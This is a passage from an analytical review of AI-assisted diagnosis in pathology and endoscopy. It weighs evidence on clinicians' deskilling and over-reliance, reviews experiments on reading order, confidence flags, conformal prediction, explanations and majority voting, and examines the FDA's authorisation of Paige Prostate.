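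*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed endoscopists at one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, matched on patients' characteristics. Detection without AI did not decline. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the hospital introduced AI seemed to improve, while the others showed no significant change.

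The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for an observational study at one hospital, and the commentary notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a harm from AI.

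*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, reports that doctors in the Japanese data found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, with more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, and it would be surprising if AI made doctors miss half of them. Patients with more serious disease may instead have gone more often to the rooms without AI, despite the matching. In that case, the detection rate in those rooms may have held up because more of the patients had something to find, and the study would be less reassuring about loss of skill.

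### Whether AI can teach

AI could also improve skill by giving trainees faster feedback. A program can point out a missed focus of cancer at once, whereas a trainee who reads a slide alone may wait hours for a senior colleague to do so. Researchers have to test trainees later without the program to find out whether they have learned anything.

A Norwegian trial compared polyp detection in colonoscopy before, during and after AI use. The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but it seems to have ended when the AI was removed. The group's detection rate was 36.3 percent in the last phase, compared with 31.9 percent in the first. However, the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. After the researchers adjusted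 for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio for detection in the last phase compared with the first was 1.03.

That result does not rule out that AI harmed trainees either. The last phase took place on average about 17 months after the first, and trainees might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, their lack of progress could mean that AI did some harm. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so they may have improved little even without AI. A control group that trained without AI over the same period would have helped settle this.

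Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with and without AI. They reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of those trained with AI. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference. The better results would also show lasting skill only if the doctors performed the later colonoscopies without AI.

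The effect on pathology trainees may depend on when they see the program's output. A resident who searches a biopsy core before seeing what the program found gets practice and feedback, while one who sees the outlines from the start gets mainly confirmation. The colonoscopy studies cannot test this difference because the program marks growths while the doctor is still looking.

### Computer-assisted Pap smear screening

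Pathology laboratories have used similar tools for more than 20 years. In cervical screening, laboratory staff called cytotechnologists search Pap smears for abnormal cells, traditionally by examining the whole slide. The US authorities approved the ThinPrep Imaging System in 2003 and a competitor, FocalPoint GS, in 2008, according to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*. These systems scan the slide and select the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells.

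A presentation by the ASC Cytology Taskforce (2012) describes the procedure, in which ThinPrep selects 22 areas of the slide and FocalPoint selects ten. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in these areas, they can report the smear as negative. Otherwise, they must review the whole slide. By 2012, US laboratories were screening an estimated 50 to 65 percent of more than 55 million Pap smears a year this way.

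Cytotechnologists still practise searching whole slides, but mostly slides on which they have already seen something abnormal. They get less practice at the harder task of finding a few abnormal cells on a slide that otherwise looks normal. This could weaken a skill they would need if the system failed to select the right areas.

The main trials did not measure whether readers lost skill. An FDA document describes the study behind ThinPrep's approval, in which four American laboratories read each slide manually and then, 48 days later, with the system. The study compares the two methods on the same slides, but does not show how someone reads manually after years of using the system.

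A British trial enrolled 73,266 women, according to ISRCTN's *A comparison of automated technology and manual cervical screening*. LabMedica's *manual cytology preferred to automatic method* reports that assisted reading was less sensitive than manual reading for precancerous changes of at least moderate severity, though it raised productivity by 60 to 80 percent. The lower sensitivity is a fault of the assisted method and doesn't show that anyone had lost skill. Staff preferred manual reading because they found assisted reading monotonous. Boredom might well lead people to look less carefully, but the trial's listed aims cover staff experience and satisfaction, not later skill.

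Researchers may still be able to measure whether computer assistance erodes skill. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* reports that laboratories in the Netherlands have read about 10 to 20 percent of smears with computer assistance since July 2023 and most of the rest manually. Researchers could give both groups of cytotechnologists the same unmarked slides. The groups may have differed from the start, so it would be better to test them before more laboratories switch.

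### How far the colonoscopy results apply to pathology

Among pathology tasks, looking for adenomas is most like searching a lymph node for a small metastasis or a prostate core for a few malignant glands. In grading, where the tumour is easy to see, the more likely change is that a pathologist's own grades drift towards the program's. This could make the grades better or worse, depending on whether the program or the pathologist was more accurate.

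A slide stays in the archive, where a colleague can reread it, whereas a growth that a doctor overlooks during a colonoscopy disappears from view. Laboratories can also run AI after the pathologist has finished, as the English hospitals did in the first part of their study. This order is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, and it should preserve pathologists' practice at searching. But it does not guarantee the same care, since the English pathologists knew that the program would check their work. When pathologists see the output from the start, their situation is more like that of doctors in the Polish clinics on days with AI.

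Pathologists may also use AI for only some of their work, such as prostate biopsies, and still search skin and bowel samples without it. If searching is a general skill, that practice could preserve it, but if it depends on knowing what small prostate cancers look like, practice on other organs will help less.

Pathologists might get less feedback on their performance than endoscopists do. Endoscopists can calculate their detection rate every few months, and a large drop would stand out. Pathologists have no equally simple measure. The share of biopsies they report as cancer depends mainly on which patients the urologists send, and a wrong diagnosis may take years to be discovered. A decline like the one among Polish endoscopists could therefore go unnoticed for much longer in pathology.

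### What clinicians expect

*Impact of AI in diagnostics and pathology* (Health Innovation Oxford & Thames Valley and the Centre for Personalised Medicine, 2026) reports that deskilling was a recurrent theme at a November 2025 workshop in Oxford, where clinicians, ethicists, researchers, technologists and members of the public discussed AI in diagnosis. Participants were most concerned about work in which people build judgment by seeing many normal and abnormal cases. They also feared losing what they called relational knowledge, the informal expertise that colleagues pass on to one another. If a pathologist consults a program instead of a colleague, both people may learn less. None of the experiments on AI advice measured this effect.

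The participants also expected clinicians to need new skills, including putting a program's output in context and explaining it to patients. The report does not say how many participants held each view or how many were pathologists, so it cannot show how common these opinions are in the profession.

One example in the report shows how saving time can conflict with keeping skill. A program finds no cancer in 30 of 100 samples, so in theory the pathologist could skip those 30. But the pathologist has found cancer in such samples before, so they read all of them and save little or no time. Reading them also maintains the skill that exposed the program's errors, and a pathologist who trusted the program and skipped them to save time would lose that practice.

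### A study that could settle the question

No study appears to have measured pathologists' unaided accuracy before and after long use of AI. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of any medical specialty, including studies of unassisted performance after exposure to AI. Of the nine main studies the review appraises, only the Polish one concerns retention of skill. The Norwegian and Japanese studies are not among the nine. A study of pathologists may still exist, because Sánchez selected studies for relevance and did not aim to be exhaustive.

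The English hospitals may have part of what such a study needs, because their pathologists graded a common set of cases before the project began and could grade the same set again without AI. But agreement among them could rise because they had all moved towards the program's grades, so the study would need an independent reference standard. It would also lack a comparison group, as the Polish study did.

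A stronger study would start with laboratories that do not yet use AI. Researchers would test every pathologist on unmarked slides, then choose at random which laboratories get the program first. The others would continue without it for, say, two years. Everyone would take further tests every six months, on new slides of similar difficulty. The researchers could then calculate:

effect of AI = change in the group with AI − change in the group without it

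Suppose the group with AI goes from finding 90 percent of cancers to 86 percent, and the other group goes from 90 to 89, perhaps because the later slides were slightly harder. The effect of AI is then a loss of three percentage points, because the group without AI also lost one. A change in the mix of patients may have produced a false result in Poland, but it could not do so here because everyone reads the same slides. The slides should come from past cases in which later surgery, molecular tests or the course of the disease confirmed the diagnosis.

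Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it. Such trials need fewer people than trials that assign doctors to separate groups. But if doctors lose skill while they use AI, the loss may persist into the period without it and make the two periods look alike, a problem that separate groups avoid.

For a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 85 percent, researchers would need about 680 readings of cancer slides in each group, or 34 slides for each of 20 pathologists. In practice they would need more, because readings by the same pathologist resemble each other more than readings by different pathologists.

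Pathologists may concentrate harder in a test than in routine work, so the researchers could mix some of the test slides into routine work, with the pathologists' consent and the AI switched off. If the group with AI does worse on these slides but just as well in the formal test, its members have probably lost vigilance rather than skill. A further test after a month without AI would show whether any loss disappears.

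A study should include some slides with deliberately wrong AI output, to test whether pathologists who find fewer cancers when working without AI also become worse at rejecting false labels. Trainees would need a separate comparison over several years of training, using slides chosen to show the program's typical mistakes.

The first test has to take place before a laboratory introduces AI. The Oxford report says that digital pathology is fully operational in only a minority of English laboratories, so there is still time to do this in England.

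## Experiments on ways to keep pathologists checking

Laboratories that already use AI need ways to limit over-reliance before anyone has finished a long trial of deskilling. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (*The Pathologist*, April 2026), Casu proposes explaining the AI's output, recording the pathologist's own reading first, wording alerts to prompt a check, training people in how AI fails, and regularly reviewing disagreements. Casu is chief medical officer of Elea.ai, which develops AI software for pathology. The article describes no experiment in which any of the five strategies reduced errors.

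Researchers have tested reading order, confidence displays, explanations and small interface changes on human readers, though mostly in radiology. Pathologists took part in a test of group voting. Another team used prostate biopsies to test software that can decline to answer, but without human readers. Support for planted test errors, scheduled reading without AI, and links between a generated sentence and the slide comes mainly from argument rather than experiments.

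### Reading order

A pathologist who sees the AI's answer before recording a diagnosis may start from that answer instead of comparing it with their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in the same 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them.

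| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy was four points higher when the AI was wrong and two points lower when it was right, though both differences could be due to chance. If these differences are real, showing the output at once gives higher overall accuracy whenever the AI is right on more than two thirds of findings, as most tools in clinical use should be. Delaying the output could therefore protect patients from the AI's errors but lower average accuracy.

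Casu expects people to examine AI advice more critically once they have committed to an answer, but the radiologists in this experiment may have ignored it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and they kept about 95 percent of the answers that contradicted it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than the radiologists who saw its output from the start. In the English prostate study, which required a check after a disagreement, pathologists changed 13 percent of the checked reports. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but what happens after a disagreement may matter as much as whether the person or the AI reads first.

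Recording an answer first did not appear to slow participants down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The delay may be greater where AI saves time by shortening the search. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier radiology research in which readers who saw the output of older detection software from the start were faster than unaided readers but less sensitive.

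*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in general medicine, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Clinicians scored 85 percent with AI first, 82 percent with AI second and 75 percent without it. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but clinicians who consulted AI first did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so staying close to its advice was likely to help on average, but the scores do not show separately how clinicians did when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

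Software can also analyze cases before any pathologist sees them. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* lists several possible roles for its prostate program, including a first reader that moves suspicious cases up the queue and a second reader that checks for missed cancers, but leaves open which is best. With a first reader, the order of the queue reveals the software's assessment even if the screen shows no label, because a pathologist who knows how the queue works can guess that the cases at the bottom are the ones the software rated as benign.

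### Confidence scores and flags

A confidence score should help readers judge when to check more carefully, but the less experienced pathologists in the throat study seem to have disregarded theirs. The dog X-ray study shows in more detail how people use such scores. Readers saw the AI's probability for every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60 percent or higher.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20 percent of the findings it had rated between 55 and 59 percent, and 48 percent of those it had rated between 60 and 65. The small rise in probability can hardly justify this 28-point jump. Among radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the shares were 25 and 40 percent. They changed almost none of their answers afterward, so most of their 15-point rise must come from the findings themselves. The other 13 points of the 28-point jump are a rough estimate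 of the triangle flag's effect. Readers apparently responded much more to the flag than to the number beside it.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 student and qualified radiographers a heatmap colouring the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, then the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The students' accuracy still fell when the AI was wrong. Everyone saw the percentage, so the experiment cannot show whether accuracy would have fallen further without it.

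An alert on uncertain cases would be harder to overlook than a number. The throat researchers proposed a pop-up, and Casu recommends presenting outputs as "for review" instead of "confirmed". An alert would flag an error only if the program had rated that case as uncertain. In the throat study, an alert would have appeared for every carcinoma the program missed, but for only one of the three cases it wrongly labelled as carcinoma.

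### Software that declines to answer

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when software should leave a case to a person. It compares each new case with a calibration set, a group of cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use for training.

Suppose a program gives every biopsy a probability of cancer. Its developers set aside 19 biopsies with cancer and 19 benign ones, and they tolerate an error rate of 10 percent. For a new biopsy, the software calculates:

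p(cancer) = (known cancers with an equal or lower probability + 1) ÷ 20

p(benign) = (known benign biopsies with an equal or higher probability + 1) ÷ 20

It keeps every label with a p above 0.10.

| | Biopsy A | Biopsy B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's probability of cancer | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Known cancers with an equal or lower probability | 0 | 3 |
| p(cancer) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known benign biopsies with an equal or higher probability | 14 | 4 |
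| p(benign) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Labels kept | Benign | Benign and cancer |

Biopsy A gets a diagnosis, while biopsy B goes to a pathologist. A program that calls everything below 0.50 benign would have called both benign. If neither label passes, the biopsy resembles neither group and also needs a pathologist.

In the long run, the software drops the true label in at most about 10 percent of cases, if new biopsies come from the same source as the calibration set. A program could meet this target by keeping both labels in every case, because that never counts as an error. The share of cases it leaves undecided therefore matters as much as its error rate.

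In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a program for prostate biopsies and set the tolerated error rate for detecting cancer at 0.1 percent. They tested it on biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training set, and on unusual tissue, such as rare forms of cancer and benign changes that look like cancer.

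| | Usual biopsies (794) | Unusual tissue (179) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program alone | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Errors with conformal prediction | 1 (0.1%) | 3 (2%) |
| Biopsies left to a pathologist | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |

A pathologist would have to review about 13 open cases for every error avoided on the usual biopsies, and between three and four on the unusual tissue. The method sent most of the difficult material to a person.

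It was much less useful for grading. The software alone chose the wrong grade for 117 of 354 cancers. With a tolerated error rate of 20 percent, errors fell to 62, but the software gave a single correct grade for only 132 cancers and listed several possible grades for 153. These shortlists may still have some value. On another set of biopsies, they included 83 percent of the individual grades chosen by 23 specialists, so the software's uncertainty roughly matched the disagreement among experts.

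The guarantee failed on slides from other scanners and laboratories, where errors exceeded the tolerated rate. However, a statistical comparison with the calibration set detected the mismatch using 10 to 49 biopsies. A laboratory could run this comparison before it starts using a program.

No pathologist read cases with the software in this study. To estimate the combined accuracy, Olsson and colleagues assumed that pathologists would judge the cases the software left open as well as experts do. Pathologists might do so, but they might also read the other 78 percent less carefully because the software had marked them as certain. The same concern applies to AQuA, which rejects doubtful computer-generated stains.

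### Heatmaps and other explanations

If an AI gives a wrong answer for a bad reason, its explanation should expose that reason. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, observed how often readers look at such explanations. Thirty-two pathologists, residents and medical students marked mitoses in 48 images of meningioma, a brain tumour, first alone and then, more than three months later, with AI. They could right-click on any cell the AI had marked to open a card with a heatmap, confidence scores, the likely phase of cell division and ten similar examples.

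Three participants hardly used the AI. Fourteen of the other 29 never opened a card, and only four opened more than half of them. Cards stayed open for about four seconds on average. The researchers suspect that time pressure outweighed the benefit of the explanations.

Radiologists in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues looked at heatmaps more often, but this had little effect. Ninety-two radiologists rated 15 pairs of mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a real AI. The researchers had deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Some participants got no explanation, some could open a heatmap, and others could also open a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Participants opened the heatmap in 83 percent of the cases where one was available.

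Participants were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference to their errors. The pilot study had seven groups averaging about 13 people each, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, and heatmaps from a real program might work differently.

A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the program, not whether the program interpreted it correctly. If the program mistakes an inflamed gland for cancer, the heatmap may highlight the same gland a pathologist would examine. The program in the Stanford liver experiment displayed heatmaps, and its wrong answers still misled pathologists.

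Prototypes are earlier cases that resemble the new one, so readers can compare them. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a test in which nine radiologists first read breast ultrasound images alone, then saw matched prototypes and the program's estimate of cancer risk. Because they saw both at once, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the prototypes from that of the estimate.

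Some results are more favourable. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit in a study of four radiologists who classified suspicious lesions on 200 mammogram images. But a better average does not prove that the readers caught more of the program's errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt an AI that explained its output, and found the explanations useful for confirming or challenging it. Greater willingness is a benefit only if the explanations also help radiologists reject wrong answers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also raise the possibility that an elaborate explanation could make a wrong answer look well founded.

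### Boxes and saved results

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two simpler changes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI for the first reading, but in the other three they saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal" from a fictitious AI that was wrong on 12 images. The researchers varied whether the AI's result would supposedly stay in the patient's file and whether a box outlined the suspicious area.

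| Errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 images) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (8 images) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results greatly increased both missed cancers and false alarms. Adding a box significantly reduced missed cancers, and the promise to delete the result significantly reduced false alarms. The reductions in false alarms with the box and in missed cancers with the promise were not significant, although according to the paper's summary the box reduced both kinds of error.

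The analysis included only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had partly guessed the study's purpose. Each percentage for missed cancers is therefore based on about 20 readings, and the box's benefit amounts to two or three of them. The radiologists also always did the reading with boxes last, after seeing the images three times, so practice may account for some of the benefit.

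It is unclear why boxes reduced missed cancers, since no box appeared on images that the AI called normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes made the abnormal cases easier and left radiologists with more attention for the rest. They attribute the effect of deleting the AI's output to liability, because a recorded disagreement with the AI might later count against the radiologist. But if a hospital deletes the output, nobody can later check whether it contributed to a wrong diagnosis. A small reduction in false alarms does not seem worth losing that evidence.

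### Votes among several readers

A pathologist who accepts a wrong output might be outvoted by colleagues. If three readers each have the same chance p of being wrong about a case, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

| One reader wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

A majority vote removes most errors when each reader is usually right, but adds errors when most readers are likely to be misled. The readers' average error rate may not show which will happen. Suppose a program is wrong on 100 slides and each reader accepts 20 of its errors. A vote of three leaves about ten errors if every slide has a 20 percent chance of misleading each reader independently, but all 20 if the same 20 slides mislead everyone.

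In the throat experiment, when the program missed a carcinoma, readers also missed it in 40 percent of their readings. According to the formula, a vote of three readers would have lowered this only to about 35 percent. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye screening, where having a further reader settle disagreements can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not share it.

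Gu and colleagues had better results with mitoses. They put participants' AI-assisted answers into random groups, without having the participants meet, and kept each cell that more than half of a group had marked as a mitosis. Precision is the share of marked cells that were mitoses, and recall is the share of all mitoses that readers marked. The reference standard used an antibody stain that highlights dividing cells.

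| | One reader with AI | Three readers with AI | Nine readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.4% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 73.5% | 96.4% | 96.7% | not applicable |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 77.9% | 85.2% | 87.8% | not applicable |

The third row counts only cells that the reader or group had judged correctly without AI and that the AI then got wrong. The experiment on tumour percentages lacked this denominator. Single readers gave up a correct answer for about 27 percent of these cells, compared with below 4 percent when three readers voted. The AI's false marks persuaded some readers, but seldom more than half of them.

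These figures probably overstate the benefit of voting. The statistical tests treated 100 groups of each size as independent, although the groups overlapped and all came from the same 29 people. After the unaided round, participants also received a report of their mistakes on the same images, which may have helped them later. Even so, the gain in precision was significant only for groups of five or more, and recall did not improve significantly at any size. The AI alone was still more precise than nine readers who used it.

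Voting also takes more of pathologists' time. One reader took about 23 minutes for the 48 images with AI, so three would need over an hour in total, plus the time to coordinate them. Gu and colleagues suggest using small groups when both the AI and the readers are confident and larger ones for difficult cases. A laboratory might get more from a small group by hiding the AI's output from one member, whose mistakes would then be less likely to match the program's. The experiment did not test this.

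### Training on a tool's known failures

A general warning about AI seems to do little. In the mammography experiment with heatmaps, radiologists first watched a video on AI's pitfalls, its strengths, or both, or watched no video, and the groups' errors did not differ significantly. Gu and colleagues told readers in a prominent message to rely on their own judgment. Single readers still abandoned many correct answers, but the study had no comparison group without the message.

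Training would have to teach pathologists which outputs to doubt rather than simply make them more suspicious, because the mammography readers were wrong 70 percent of the time when they disagreed with the AI. If a prostate program often labels inflamed glands as cancer, for example, pathologists could practise on a set of inflamed and malignant glands that the program has labelled, some correctly and some wrongly.

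Casu recommends exercises of this kind, in which the AI is demonstrably wrong. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* gives real radiology examples for teaching, but it is a review and does not test whether studying them reduces readers' mistakes. A proper test would include new cases with the same type of failure and others with a different type, because pathologists might learn to catch the AI's errors on inflamed glands but still overlook a lymphoma that it missed.

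Chatzistamou (2026), in *The Most Important AI Skill?*, argues that residents must learn basic diagnostic skills first and should examine cases before they see an algorithm's suggestion. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* proposes a similar order for medical education in general, in which students form and justify their own list of possible diagnoses and then use AI to challenge it. Chatzistamou's article is an opinion piece, and the other paper describes its model as conceptual and not experimentally validated.

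### Planted errors and practice without AI

A laboratory could also measure how often its pathologists catch wrong AI output. It would add archived cases with settled diagnoses to the daily work, attach a wrong AI label to some of them, and reveal the error after the pathologist gives a diagnosis. No current patient's care would depend on these diagnoses, provided the software kept the test reports out of medical records. Researchers already plant errors in reader experiments, but to measure reliance on AI over a few sessions rather than to keep readers vigilant for years.

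The estimated catch rate would be imprecise for any one pathologist. Suppose a pathologist reads 4,000 cases a year and one in 100 contains a planted error. If the pathologist catches 32 of the 40 errors, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 65 to 90 percent. An estimate for a whole department would be more precise.

Planting more errors would make the estimate more precise but could damage trust in correct advice. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations, and participants trusted it less by the end. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited the number of wrong suggestions for this reason. Planted errors would also have to resemble the tool's real ones, because pathologists who learn to spot obvious fakes may be no better at noticing a plausible mistake.

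Scheduled reading without AI is meant instead to preserve the skill of searching and grading. But if pathologists switch the software off for one day a week, that day's patients lose any benefit it provides. Practice on archived slides avoids this problem but takes extra time. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such a schedule prevents a loss of skill.

### Links from a sentence to the slide

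Drafts written by generative models need another kind of check, because each sentence may contain a separate claim. One proposal is to link every sentence to the region of the slide that supports it. A pathologist who reads "tumour surrounds a nerve" could click on it and see the nerve at high magnification. This would make a draft almost as quick to check as a coloured outline.

A model that hallucinates a finding may also link it to plausible tissue, a weakness that PathGLS shares. Experience with explanation cards also suggests that many pathologists would not click the link. The software could instead show the image next to the sentence, though this would lengthen the draft.

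Links from sentences in the draft report to regions of the slide work best for a finding in one place. "No invasion" depends on the whole specimen, so no single region can confirm it. Links also cannot reveal a tumour that the draft omits. If the draft states a molecular result that the slide cannot show, links do not help, and filtering the training text is better suited to preventing the error. An experiment could plant errors in drafts and compare how often pathologists catch them with and without links.

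## What regulators and professional bodies require

Paige Prostate reached the US market on terms that require a pathologist to finish reading the slide and choose a diagnosis before opening the program's output. These terms offer less protection when the output is wrong and the pathologist believes it.

### Why the intended use matters

A manufacturer has to state a device's intended use, which covers what it is for, who should use it and at what point in the work. Regulators judge the evidence against that statement. A second-read tool runs after the pathologist has examined the slide, so the pathologist has already had a full chance to find any cancer it misses. A first-read tool sorts or marks slides before the pathologist looks, so its mistakes can determine which tissue anyone examines.

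Paige's *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* describes a possible pre-screening role for Paige Prostate, based on a study of 1,876 biopsy cores. Pathologists would read only the 589 cores that the program classed as suspicious or as unlike its training material. They would skip the other 1,287 (68.6 percent), all of which they would examine if the program were used as a second reader. The reported negative predictive value is 99.2 percent, meaning that 99.2 percent of the cores labelled benign really are benign. Roughly ten of the skipped cores would therefore contain cancer, although some of those patients would still get the right diagnosis from another core.

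A hospital can also use a product in ways that its authorisation in another country doesn't cover. The English and Dutch hospitals used Paige software that proposes grades, and in the last part of the English study pathologists could open the output at any time. The US authorisation of Paige Prostate covers neither practice.

### The study behind the US authorisation

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021, under the number DEN200080, through a pathway for new types of low- to moderate-risk device. It explains its reasons in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, which Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces at length. The authorised program does not measure or grade cancer.

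The evidence came from the experiment that Raciti and colleagues later published. The FDA's analysis left out 83 of the 610 slides because they came from patients already in the set. It also counted a deferral as correct only on cancer slides, while the published paper counted a deferral as correct on any slide.

The FDA's summary gives averages for the 16 pathologists. Multiplying them by 16 recovers the number of readings that changed.

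| Change after seeing the output | Cancer slides (2,736 readings) | Benign slides (5,696 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 213 | 156 |
| From right to wrong | 12 | 96 |

Sensitivity rose from 89.5 to 96.8 percent. Specificity rose from 88.4 to 89.5 percent, which could be chance. Of the 96 losses on benign slides, 83 were deferrals, a mild kind of loss. In the other 13, a pathologist changed a correct benign reading to cancer.

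The FDA looked at correct readings that became wrong. But its tables combine slides the program got right with slides it got wrong, so they don't show how often pathologists accepted the program's answer when it was wrong.

The benefit also varied widely between readers. One pathologist's sensitivity rose by 24 points and another's by 19. Without those two, the average gain would have been 5.3 points instead of 7.3. The two specialists in urological pathology gained 0.6 and 5.3 points.

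The FDA expected the benefit to a patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3 percent. Pathologists in the experiment could not order extra stains. Patients also usually have about a dozen cores, so a cancer missed in one may be found in another. Extra stains would presumably also have prevented some of the harm from false alarms.

### How the FDA treated wrong output and over-reliance

The FDA's summary lists two risks to health, a false negative and a false positive, but does not list over-reliance separately. The FDA relies on performance testing and labelling to reduce both risks, and the labelling must describe the program's limits. The FDA's letter to the company adds that the output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis".

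In its public announcement, the FDA said that a qualified pathologist, who knows the patient's history and can order more tests, also reduces the risk of a wrong result. This is reasonable when the pathologist reads critically. But automation bias is a failure to read critically, so the pathologist's presence alone isn't enough to protect against it.

The reader study partly fills the gap, because it tested pathologists and the program together. But the readers worked in a single session and knew they would see the program's answer after each unaided reading. If that made some of them less careful in the unaided readings, as happened with one English pathologist who skipped a stain, the study would overstate the program's benefit.

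Another weakness of the described workflow is that it covers only changes towards cancer. When the program flags a slide that the pathologist called benign or deferred, the pathologist looks again and may move the answer towards cancer. Yet in 168 readings, pathologists changed "cancer" or "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the output, correctly in 156 and wrongly in 12. They apparently took the absence of a flag as reassurance, which is also what the English pathologists valued most. In practice, a deferral usually leads to a stain or a colleague's opinion, so this reassurance can lead pathologists to skip a check.

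### The rule for later products

The authorisation created a new class of device, and later products of the same type must meet the conditions in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*. The manufacturer must test intended users with and without the software, including on difficult cases, and describe situations in which the software may fail. On the label, the manufacturer must limit the software to a supporting role and tell users to carry out their full standard evaluation of the slide.

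The software will usually get some difficult cases wrong, so a study under this rule can reveal over-reliance. But the rule does not require the manufacturer to report over-reliance separately. It also sets no minimum improvement and does not require planted errors or a later test of pathologists working without the software.

These conditions put the software in class II, the FDA's middle tier of risk. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices* calls this a "less burdensome process" for manufacturers. They can now bring a new product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* lists Galen Second Read, a prostate program from Ibex, as cleared this way in January 2025.

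The FDA has also authorised ArteraAI Prostate under a separate class II rule. This tool estimates how a cancer will behave, so a second read has little meaning for it.

### Products for first reading

Manufacturers appear to give their software a larger role in Europe than in the United States. Discoveries in Health Policy's *How Far Away Are AI-Generated Path Reports?* (2026) reports that Aiforia and Ibex describe first-read and automated-reporting workflows for their European products, while US authorisations mostly keep software in a supporting or second-read role. It also reports that Ibex sells a product called Second Read in the United States. The post is credited to an "AI Guest Author", so it is a weak source for what any product's certificate permits.

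Europe isn't always more permissive than the United States. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from the body that advises England's health service, describes using the program "in addition to standard care". US regulators have long accepted cervical screening systems that do a form of first reading by choosing which areas staff examine first.

First reading could still be the better choice for some tasks. It saves more time, and the dog X-ray experiment suggested that showing an accurate program's output immediately might raise average accuracy. But a second-read study can't show that first reading is better, because its readers have already searched every slide themselves. A study of first reading would have to follow up the slides that the program clears and test pathologists who see its output from the start.

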